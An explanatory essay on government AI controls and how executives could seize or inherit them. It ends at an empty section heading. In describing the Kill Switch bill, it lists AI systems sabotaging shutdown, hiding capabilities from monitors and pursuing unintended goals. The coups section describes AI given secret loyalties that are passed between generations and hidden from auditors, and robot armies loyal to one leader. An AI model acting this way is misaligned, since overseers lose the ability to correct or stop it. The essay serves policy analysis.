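# Executive seizure and political inheritance of centralized AI controls

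## What the controls are and how they could change hands

Central AI controls are the registers, licences, chokepoint authority and emergency powers that let a government see, permit or stop work on advanced artificial intelligence. Supporters want them because the most capable models may help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and may escape their developers' control. The concern here is that a sitting government could use the controls against its rivals, or lawfully pass them to a successor that does. Most current examples are American because the leading developers are in the United States and, in June 2026, the government there began intervening in the release of individual models.

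### Why a government can control advanced AI at all

Governments usually struggle to control software because anyone can copy it. Advanced AI is an exception because developing it requires so much specialized hardware. A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data, and the results improve fairly predictably as both grow. The chips and data centres that do this work are called compute. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that compute for the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. A developer at the frontier (the leading edge of capability) typically needs more than 100,000 top-end chips.

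Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were of this kind, so a rule aimed at them has little effect on the rest of the electronics industry. They also come from very few firms. Nvidia dominates their design and TSMC their fabrication, while ASML and a few others build the machines that chip factories need.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three properties that make compute a better point of control for governments than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because training needs buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because sellers can refuse to supply chips. And it is quantifiable, because officials can count the operations (individual arithmetic steps) in a training run and set a threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that large data centres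 are visible in satellite images and give off a distinctive heat signature.

The number of developers is small too. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models. An official could reach most of the world's strongest models by contacting perhaps a dozen companies.

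This control is incomplete. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it loses control over who runs them. More efficient algorithms and training spread over several sites also reduce the need for a big data centre to train a capable model. Ansari thinks the period of such concentrated chip-making is already ending.

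### Four kinds of control

A compute register is an official record of who holds large amounts of compute and where the chips are. Fuller versions also record which customers are training large models. A register can't stop a training run by itself, but anyone who wants to stop one has to find it first. Cloud companies already hold much of the data a register would need, because they log chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in settings where nobody was trying to hide it.

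The United States came closest to a register under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and cloud companies had to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the model threshold in about twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but EU regulators rely on the developers' own figures.

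As of December 2026, everything more ambitious is a proposal. The 2025 draft agreement would require owners of chip clusters to report them, and inspectors would check the reports against several years of sales records. Senator Mark Warner introduced bills in July 2026 for a public registry of frontier models and for yearly disclosures by data centres that draw 25 megawatts or more. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), thought the bills unlikely to pass in that form before the session ended.

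Licensing goes further, because nobody may train, release or export a model without official permission. An official can stop a model by refusing permission or by not answering the request. China has a somewhat similar system. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, the Chinese government can veto any AI product its citizens might use and decides what such products may say.

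In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly denies creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) analyzes the procedure. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, runs a classified test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access to the model 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't define "trusted partners" or say what happens after that release or when the public gets the model.

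Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-licensing law to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models, which the company then withdrew worldwide. OpenAI soon limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Some form of licensing therefore exists in practice, without a statute establishing it or public rules. The review framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described what outsiders could not tell about it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules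 for AI model release*.

A government can have access to AI systems without the power to block their release, as it would under one of Warner's bills. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release or face fines of $100,000 a day or more, but the agency could only offer advice.

Chokepoint authority lets an official cripple an AI developer through its suppliers, by ordering its chip supplier or cloud provider to stop serving it. A chokepoint is a node in a supply or information network that others cannot bypass, so whoever controls it can deny them access. The idea comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how privileged states use such nodes against third parties.

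Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions also cover ASML's most advanced chip-making machines, but other countries hold parts of the supply chain and have to cooperate. Officials have less control after a sale because the rules give them no way to check where a chip ends up. Congress may try to close that gap. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on where chips are, was going into the Senate's annual defence bill. O'Gara and colleagues describe a much stronger control, which engineers have yet to make robust, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. Whoever issued those licences would control the use of every such chip throughout its working life.

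An emergency power lets an official order a running system to stop. The fullest American text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after any of these incidents:

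- the system, or someone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by the system kills ten or more people or does $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The Secretary could then cut off users, suspend the system or shut it down, in proportion to the incident, and would have to report to Congress. A company that disobeyed would risk fines of up to $20 million a day.

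A company that wants to appeal has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and it must ask the same Secretary who gave the order. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary has not answered after five days, the request counts as denied. A federal appeals court can review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for that court, and a ruling some months later may do little to help a company that is losing its main product.

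None of this is law as of December 2026. In September the Senate declined to fast-track a separate proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A week later lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

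### Seizure and inheritance

AI controls can come to serve the wrong ends through executive seizure or political inheritance. Executive seizure is a sitting government's use of the controls outside their purpose or legal limits. Suppose a law lets a licensing office reject models only on safety grounds. The president's chief of staff tells the office to deliberately lose the license application of a company whose founder has been paying for opposition advertisements. The office complies, and the company's model is never released.

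In political inheritance, the controls pass lawfully, with the office, to a successor who may use them differently. Suppose a government sets up a compute register to find dangerous training runs, uses it for nothing else, and loses an election. The new minister immediately takes over the register, its staff and its passwords. Within a year, the new majority amends the law by an ordinary vote to let the police search the register for newspapers and charities that run their own models.

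The difference affects what remedy a court can offer. In the case of the lost paperwork, a judge can apply the existing statute against the chief of staff. The amended statute permits the search of the register, so a judge would have to look for grounds to stop it in a constitution, if there is one. Both routes can also occur together, when a successor inherits a power lawfully and then exceeds it.

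How much power a successor inherits depends on small details of a bill's wording. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year, so a later Secretary could include smaller firms without going back to Congress. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require government evaluation of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under that bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

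### How officials could misuse the controls

Critics from several parts of the political spectrum have described what a bad holder of these powers might do. Some of their examples are hypothetical, but they think others have already happened.

- Punishing a disfavoured company, by refusing it a licence or cutting off its supplies. The R Street Institute, in *The Fable Fiasco*, accuses the Commerce Department of this in its June order against Anthropic, a company already in a legal fight with the Pentagon.
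- Favouring an ally. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee getting early access to the best models before an election as a "trusted partner" while its Democratic counterpart gets none. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model and clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested.
- Extracting money or concessions. When official approval is all that stands between a company and its revenue, the James Madison Institute argues, an administration can ask for something in return.
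- Surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues favour research into reporting built into chips, yet they accept that a careless design would give governments a new way to watch their citizens and suppress legitimate activity.
- Silencing critics, for example by secretly making release depend on what a model will and won't say about the government.
- Reserving the strongest models for the government. Just Security notices that nothing in the June order prevents the government and a developer from keeping a model among themselves and a few partners indefinitely.

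Of these abuses, surveillance requires only a register. The others mostly require discretion over who gets permission, access or chips. They become much easier when the criteria are secret, because an outsider then cannot tell whether a refusal was based on safety or spite.

### Where the two positions part

The loaded-weapon argument is that governments should not prepare these powers in advance, because whoever later holds office can use them. The opposing position is that governments should build the controls now, with limits written in, because a government without them will improvise in a crisis.

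People on the second side see the events of 2026 as evidence for their view. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House acting on Anthropic's Mythos model with no specific legal authority and no thresholds, and attributes this to years of failure to legislate. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls its strategy "radical optionality", which means preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about AI later.

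A rough formula helps to locate the disagreement. The harm that a new control adds is about

*p* × *d* × *f*,

where *p* is the chance that a hostile executive comes to hold it (one willing to use it against rivals or critics), *d* is the damage it would allow beyond what that executive could do anyway, and *f* is the fraction of this damage that the limits fail to prevent. If any of the three is close to zero, the loaded-weapon argument loses most of its force. If all three are large, the control has to prevent a great deal of harm from AI itself to be worth having.

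The probability of a hostile executive, *p*, depends largely on how often democracies like the United States break down, completely or partially. The relevant period is the life of the control, which may be decades, rather than one term of office.

What new controls add to existing powers, *d*, is hard to determine. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* found several existing statutes that might be used to track or license frontier AI, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic without a new law, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged its legal authority plausible. If a president can already do that much, a licensing statute with public criteria might even reduce the executive's discretion. A compute register would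 add to existing powers, because it would give the executive a list of companies it might want to stop.

The second position is most vulnerable on *f*, whether limits survive a hostile executive. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) asks Congress for a law that binds both this administration and the next, but concedes that no statute can stop a future administration from acting differently. It argues that a statute can still give companies a standard to point to and courts a standard to enforce. That helps only while courts rule in time and officials obey them. *p* and *f* are therefore not independent, because the executives most likely to abuse a control are also the most likely to ignore or repeal the limits on it. A limit that has held for years under law-abiding governments may tell us little about whether it would hold under a government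 that disregards the law.

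## The case against building emergency controls in advance

The loaded-weapon argument takes its name from US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In 1942 the army had ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry, including citizens, out of much of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, stayed, and a federal court convicted him for it. A majority of the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, a ruling Jackson thought was more dangerous than the order itself.

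Jackson reasoned that a military order seldom outlasts the emergency, and the next commander can revoke it, but a ruling that the order is constitutional does not expire. The principle the judges approved "lies about like a loaded weapon, ready for the hand of any authority" with a plausible claim of urgent need. He feared that each use of it would make the next one easier to justify.

He had a recent example in the case of Gordon Hirabayashi. Eighteen months earlier, the Court had upheld a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry, and the Chief Justice had written repeatedly that the ruling covered only the curfew. Now the majority cited that ruling as grounds for expelling people from their homes.

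Jackson wanted judges to refuse to enforce the order, but not to stop the army, so that the army would act on its own responsibility and leave no precedent behind. He didn't expect judges to achieve much if the war power fell into unscrupulous hands. The legal scholar John Barrett (2005), in *Justice Jackson's Korematsu Dissent*, admires this candour about how weak courts are against a wartime executive. But a leader whom courts can't restrain has little reason to care what they have approved. The best answer to this puzzle is probably that even this leader needs soldiers, clerks and company lawyers, many of whom will carry out an order only if it is lawful.

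Jackson's prediction has held up only in part. No later government used the Korematsu ruling to expel a racial group, a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and the Supreme Court disowned the ruling in 2018. But the 2018 decision also upheld a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought it relied on much the same reasoning as Korematsu.

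### From a principle to a switch

Jackson was writing about a legal doctrine. Americans had a similar argument about a statutory power in June 2010, when Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper proposed letting the president declare a national cyber emergency and give orders to the operators of critical networks. Critics called this power an "internet kill switch".

The sponsors replied that the president already had a much blunter power under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president close or take over wire communications in a war or under the threat of one. Their bill covered only critical infrastructure, and an amended version capped an emergency at 120 days unless Congress agreed to more. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet during mass protests. The senators' next draft expressly denied the president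 any authority to shut down the internet, but Congress never passed that one either. The opponents had prevented a new power, but Section 706, which is older and broader, is still law.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden extended the worry to surveillance systems. Snowden, a systems administrator for an NSA contractor, had leaked documents on the agency's surveillance programmes and explained why to *Guardian* journalists in Hong Kong. *Turnkey Tyranny*, an entry on the history of that phrase, quotes the passage it comes from. Snowden said that only policy restrains the system, and that policies change. He predicted that a new leader would one day cite some crisis and "flip the switch" on the existing system, and that the public would by then have no means of resisting.

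Snowden also thought he had already seen one such power pass from one president to the next. In the interview text carried by Common Dreams' *NSA Whistleblower Revealed* (2013), he says he put off leaking in 2008 because he believed Barack Obama's promises, and that Obama then continued his predecessor's policies. This is one insider's account of political inheritance, and the argument fits less well with what happened in 2015, when, after the leaks, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

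### The argument in five premises

Put together, these warnings give an argument that applies to any emergency power:

1. The control outlasts its builders.
2. Some later holder will be hostile.
3. A ready control lowers the cost and delay of abuse.
4. The limits on the control depend on institutions that a hostile holder can weaken.
5. The harm may be irreversible, because the holder can use the control to stay in power.

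The conclusion is that a government should not build the control in advance, even if it trusts itself completely.

The first four premises are empirical, as is the size of the chance in the fifth. Deciding how heavily to weigh a small chance of permanent loss requires a value judgement. The conclusion also needs a sixth premise, often unstated, that going without the control does less harm than having it.

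The evidence on the first premise is mixed. Section 706 has lasted for more than ninety years. But Congress repealed a different emergency power in 1971, a 1950 statute that let the US government detain suspected subversives and that no president ever used. Turner Loesel notes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (James Madison Institute, 2026) that President Trump rescinded President Biden's reporting rules for AI developers within hours of taking office. Executive orders are evidently easy to remove, but statutes are harder, and a mechanism built into a chip lasts as long as the chip does.

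The risk described in the second premise grows the longer a control lasts. If, for illustration, each four-year presidential term had an independent 5% chance of bringing a hostile president, a control that expired after one term would carry a 5% risk, and one that lasted ten terms would carry a risk of 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The real rate would have to be estimated from the historical record of democratic breakdown, but even a low rate per term can produce a high risk over the life of a control.

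The third premise is that having to build controls from scratch would delay a hostile president. Building a compute register takes money, staff and the cooperation of companies, and opponents can sue or leak while the work goes on. If it takes two years, that uses up half the term. The premise fails wherever the president can already use existing powers to do what the register would allow.

The Hirabayashi ruling is a small piece of evidence, but an awkward one for the fourth premise, because its limits did not hold even though the judges were not hostile at all.

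### Howard, Loesel, Ball and Buterin on AI

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is an early and influential argument against licensing AI models. Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, developers could satisfy a regulator who demanded such a guarantee only by restricting full access to the model and letting the public use it through a narrow service. The few people with full access would then have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

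Howard expects ambitious people to notice this and seek jobs at the companies that hold the models or in the government departments that decide who may build them. If he is right, the second premise is stronger than the 5% illustration suggests, because a powerful enough control attracts the people most likely to abuse it. He thinks a licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world" and that the arrangement might be impossible to undo.

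Howard also argues that controls on training can't work, because people can steal models or train them together over the internet on gaming hardware. This conflicts with his claim that the board would be the most powerful group in the world, since a board that can't stop anyone is unlikely to have that much power. Both claims can hold only if the controls bind large, visible companies and miss everyone else. A president could still use such controls to punish one of those companies.

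Loesel worries that the conditions for approval will drift. Today the government might ask a developer to show that its model won't help users build a cyberweapon. A later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where internet platforms had to start registering their algorithms in 2022 and public AI services had to register and pass security assessments from 2023. The scheme began as a light requirement for products already in use, and regulators then started to withhold approval until a model's politics satisfied them. Loesel concludes that a chokepoint built with good intentions will "inevitably" become a political tool for whoever inherits it. The Chinese example doesn't justify "inevitably", because although registration there did turn into licensing, the same one-party state ran the scheme throughout.

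*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) objects to controls built into hardware. Some engineers propose adding a small processor to each AI chip to report its location or check what it is computing. Ball argues that domestic use of these processors would create at best a government-mandated security hole in every frontier AI chip, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all the computing done on those chips. He cites the Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, which exploited, at least in part, access that the law had required for police wiretaps. The hostile holder in the second premise may therefore be a foreign intelligence service that gained access without winning an election.

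Ball also describes how far a control can expand even when no one hostile is in charge. The Biden administration began its chip export controls in 2022 under the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on very few products. Smuggling and workarounds followed, and within a little over two years the same administration was writing rules for large data centres and advanced models around the world.

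In 2026 Ball, who had spent several months as an AI adviser in the Trump White House, used the argument against that administration. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation about the June review order, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. A successor would therefore inherit the power without any published standard for using it.

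Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the fullest account of why the harm might be permanent. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he cites a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Past tyrants had limited attention and had to work through local agents, so their opponents could usually find somewhere to regroup. AI could remove those limits. Buterin reasons that if OpenAI can serve more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, an elite of 500 might keep firm control of a whole country. If that elite also had robot armies, which would not refuse to fire, its regime might stay "locked in" for good.

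### What they would do instead

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, for defensive, decentralized and democratic acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without a central authority. *d/acc* (2025) describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket testers detect the virus after a software update, and about 60% of people follow basic advice to mask or stay at home. The outbreak dies out in two months. To defend against a dangerous AI, Buterin would fund secure software, protection from engineered diseases, and tools that help people recognise manipulation.

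Howard would regulate uses of AI and leave development alone. People who cause harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, undergo safety checks first. To keep people from making pathogens with benchtop DNA printers, he would secure the printers, which he considers a big job but smaller and less intrusive than policing the world's computers. He would also keep the strongest models open, so that defenders have them too. Loesel would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that has tested models before release since 2024 with the developers' agreement.

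Ball thinks rules on use are not enough by themselves. He proposes that government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be optional, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A hostile government could still interfere by withdrawing a body's authorization. Developers certified by that body would then lose their legal protection but could keep selling their models, which is far less damaging than losing a licence.

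The position implies that officials would improvise narrowly in an emergency, using ordinary law against a particular danger, giving their reasons, and letting the measure lapse afterwards. Jackson's dissent comes closest to a model for this, since he preferred a temporary overreach by the army to a permanent doctrine.

All of this takes time, and Howard assumed there was plenty, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast looks badly out of date. By May 2026 the White House, which had promised on taking office to leave AI alone, was considering reviewing models before release because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to software.

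Buterin takes the timing problem more seriously. AI safety researchers gave him the objection he found most compelling, that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, too soon to rely on defences alone. In *d/acc*, he first proposes legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would accept a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to shut down one company and spare another.

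This is a very strong emergency control, prepared in advance. Buterin can accept it because it can't stop some chips and leave others running, which suggests that he mainly objects to discretion over who gets to compute. Requiring all three signatures protects against chips running without permission, but the usual fear about central AI controls is that someone will stop work without good reason. Any one of the three bodies could do that alone by declining to sign. The main deterrent would be that its own side's chips would stop too.

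### Armies, tax records and quarantines

Taken at face value, the five premises would also rule out armies, tax records and public health powers. All of these outlast the people who create them and could fall into bad hands, and armies have overthrown many governments. Yet hardly anyone concludes that a democracy should have no army. Defenders of the loaded-weapon argument therefore need to explain why AI controls are different.

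One reply is that older powers need many people to cooperate. In 1972 President Nixon's staff gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate, and Walters refused. Buterin makes the same point about soldiers and border guards in *My techno-optimism*, where he credits people who refused to follow orders with opening the Berlin Wall and saving lives in the Holocaust. Central AI controls need far fewer people. Under licensing, officials can block an application by leaving it unanswered.

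Another reply is that an office that can reserve the strongest AI for the government might gain a means of ruling the country, whereas a restaurant licensing office gains no such power even though it can ruin a restaurant owner. This reply works well for licences and chokepoint authority but rather badly for a compute register, which is a list of industrial facilities much like an ordinary tax record. An argument against the register has to rely on what governments have done with other lists, such as the American use of census data against Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

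Defenders of emergency controls can also say that some dangers leave no alternative. Only an army can stop an invading army, whereas clean air and secure software can achieve some of what a quarantine or a shutdown order would. The AI safety researchers doubt that these measures can achieve enough. Others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think some technologies might be survivable only with global monitoring.

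Democracies took the danger of armies seriously, and they responded by keeping their armies but restricting them. The US Constitution, for example, forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. That precedent supports building AI controls with limits at least as much as it supports not building them.

### Whether improvising is any safer

The other main objection is that a government without an emergency power prepared in advance will still act, and may act more broadly and less lawfully. In Jackson's own case, for example, the government had no standing system in 1941 for expelling citizens by ancestry. It put one together within months from an executive order, a short statute and a general's proclamations, and removed more than 110,000 people.

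A milder example came in June 2026. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* is an essay by opponents of licensing who had already warned against a Food and Drug Administration for AI models. They judged the improvised order against Anthropic to be far worse. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, and officials did not explain it publicly. The essay calls on Congress to pass a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures, which is close to the position of people who want the controls built with limits.

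A defender can answer, as Jackson would have, that improvised measures end. The restrictions on the two models were gone by July 1, according to Conner's analysis of the licensing system. Improvised measures are also conspicuous. This order drew criticism both from people who disliked Anthropic and from people who admired it. Creating a power in advance also wouldn't stop a president from improvising. A hostile president would have both the new statute and the old emergency powers, unless Congress repealed the old ones in the same bill.

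The first of these answers is weaker than it looks. The essay expected the export controls to fall away but still held that the government had set a precedent for blocking a model and demanding a licence. An overreach is a passing incident, in Jackson's phrase, only if nobody later treats it as a rule, and officials can treat it as one without a court's help.

The loaded-weapon argument is strongest against controls that take a long time to build. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to stop two models, but a compute register or a lock inside every AI chip would take years to put in place. Refusing to build these would deny a later government something it could not quickly replace, but a well-meaning government also could not improvise them in time if a dangerous system appeared. Buterin expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop about five years later,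 so controls on large machines would provide a few years of safety at most. The register and its legal powers could remain for decades after that.

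## The case for central controls with limits written in

Supporters of creating central AI controls now, with limits written into the same law, fear that a government waiting for proof of danger will start building them too late. They also argue that governments intervene in emergencies whether or not they have prepared, that a powerful AI company could threaten democracy, and that a statute restrains the next president better than an informal arrangement.

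### When one failure is too many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far by luck. An atomic bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, no government could keep the secret for long or take those materials out of circulation, and somebody would destroy cities.

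His hypothesis is that at some level of technology such devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

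Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Threats of punishment don't work on people who don't mind dying. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and police who caught 99% of them in time would still miss 80. He concludes that states would need to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

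Such a system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and he calls the standby system "turnkey totalitarianism", much as Snowden had spoken of turnkey tyranny. Designers might reduce the risk by requiring consent from several independent parties before the system operates, but Bostrom leaves open how likely this is to work and whether the system should be built. Central controls can also change hands suddenly. According to one of his footnotes, the plotters in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

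Central AI controls are far milder than a camera around everyone's neck, and might make the camera unnecessary. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be much like the easy bomb, except that at first only a few companies could train it. If a licensing office stopped the model at those companies, the government wouldn't need to watch the billions of people who might misuse it. Someone who cares a great deal about privacy could support licensing for this reason. The argument weakens as training gets cheaper, because licensing then only allows time to develop other defences.

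Whether a central control is justified depends on the probabilities of a mass disaster and of permanent dictatorship, neither of which anybody knows well, and on how much the control would change each of them. The size of the possible disaster doesn't settle the matter, because both sides can use the same arithmetic. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people, so a control that cut the chance of losing them by a tenth of a percentage point would save 1.2 million lives on average. An opponent can do the same calculation with a small chance of permanent dictatorship.

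### Rules or improvisation

Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Laws passed in that mood would probably contain few limits. He argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might therefore lower the risk of totalitarianism, because it could pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis. If the same is true of AI controls, the loaded-weapon argument wrongly assumes that the controls can be left unbuilt, since some government will build them anyway.

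Governments do tend to act only after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Congress likewise passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. The FAA also counts against Jackson's hope that emergency measures will be temporary, because it still exists some seventy years later.

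Mark and Scher think a late response may be useless against an AI system that surpasses general human intelligence. They examine "approval regulation", under which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, publishing its weights or selling access to it. The president may already have emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model, but approval is meant to prevent the emergency.

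Written rules also let a company know what it has to do. Rozenshtein calls the June 2026 order against Anthropic a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. A company can't tell from such a letter what it must fix, and a judge has little to measure the letter against. He argues that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply meaningful standards and a defined process.

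All this assumes that officials will follow the new procedure. If Congress leaves the older powers in place, a president can use whichever has fewer conditions. Having both the new rules and improvised use of the older powers is arguably worse than having either alone.

### If nobody controls the companies

The third argument for central controls is that a company could also become powerful enough to rule, whereas opponents mostly fear the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report about AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways advanced AI could remove that check.

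A leader could replace people with an AI workforce loyal to that leader alone. In one of the report's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly decides what the robots should do when the two conflict. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10% of the robots might be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

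AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on until a later one was running military equipment. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker than the company's, or because the company withheld the training data.

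The remaining risk is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have dangerous capabilities that nobody else can match. Rising costs reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the others. Safety restrictions also contribute, since developers and governments will keep the most dangerous models from the public. A licence that covers only release could increase the concentration of power it was meant to prevent, because a company that is refused permission to release a model can still use it internally.

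Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Developers should also let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, maintain security that binds even senior executives, and share capabilities with several outside parties. Governments should make these measures compulsory and buy military AI from more than one supplier. No single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Legislators from all major parties should receive information about what models can do and how companies use their compute, which would make it harder for a president to keep a register for private use. The report also suggests that regulation could require approval before certain dangerous kinds of development or deployment.

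The argument so far supports central controls, but the report lists heads of state and military officials as likely plotters alongside the leaders of AI companies. It describes five scenarios that end in an actual or attempted seizure of power, and a company chief executive is responsible in only one of them. In three, a government first brings AI development under central control. Davidson told AXRP that established democracies resist military coups well but executive coups much less well. He also thought current law might allow the US military to program robot soldiers simply to obey the president.

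Both sides can therefore cite the report. Opponents of central controls can point to its advice against a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary. Supporters can reply that the power to stop a model is different from the power to run one, and that an office that can only refuse permission can't direct an army of robots. That reply is sound as long as the office has no access to the models, but it fails if officials can demand exclusive use of a model as a condition of approval.

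### Binding the next government

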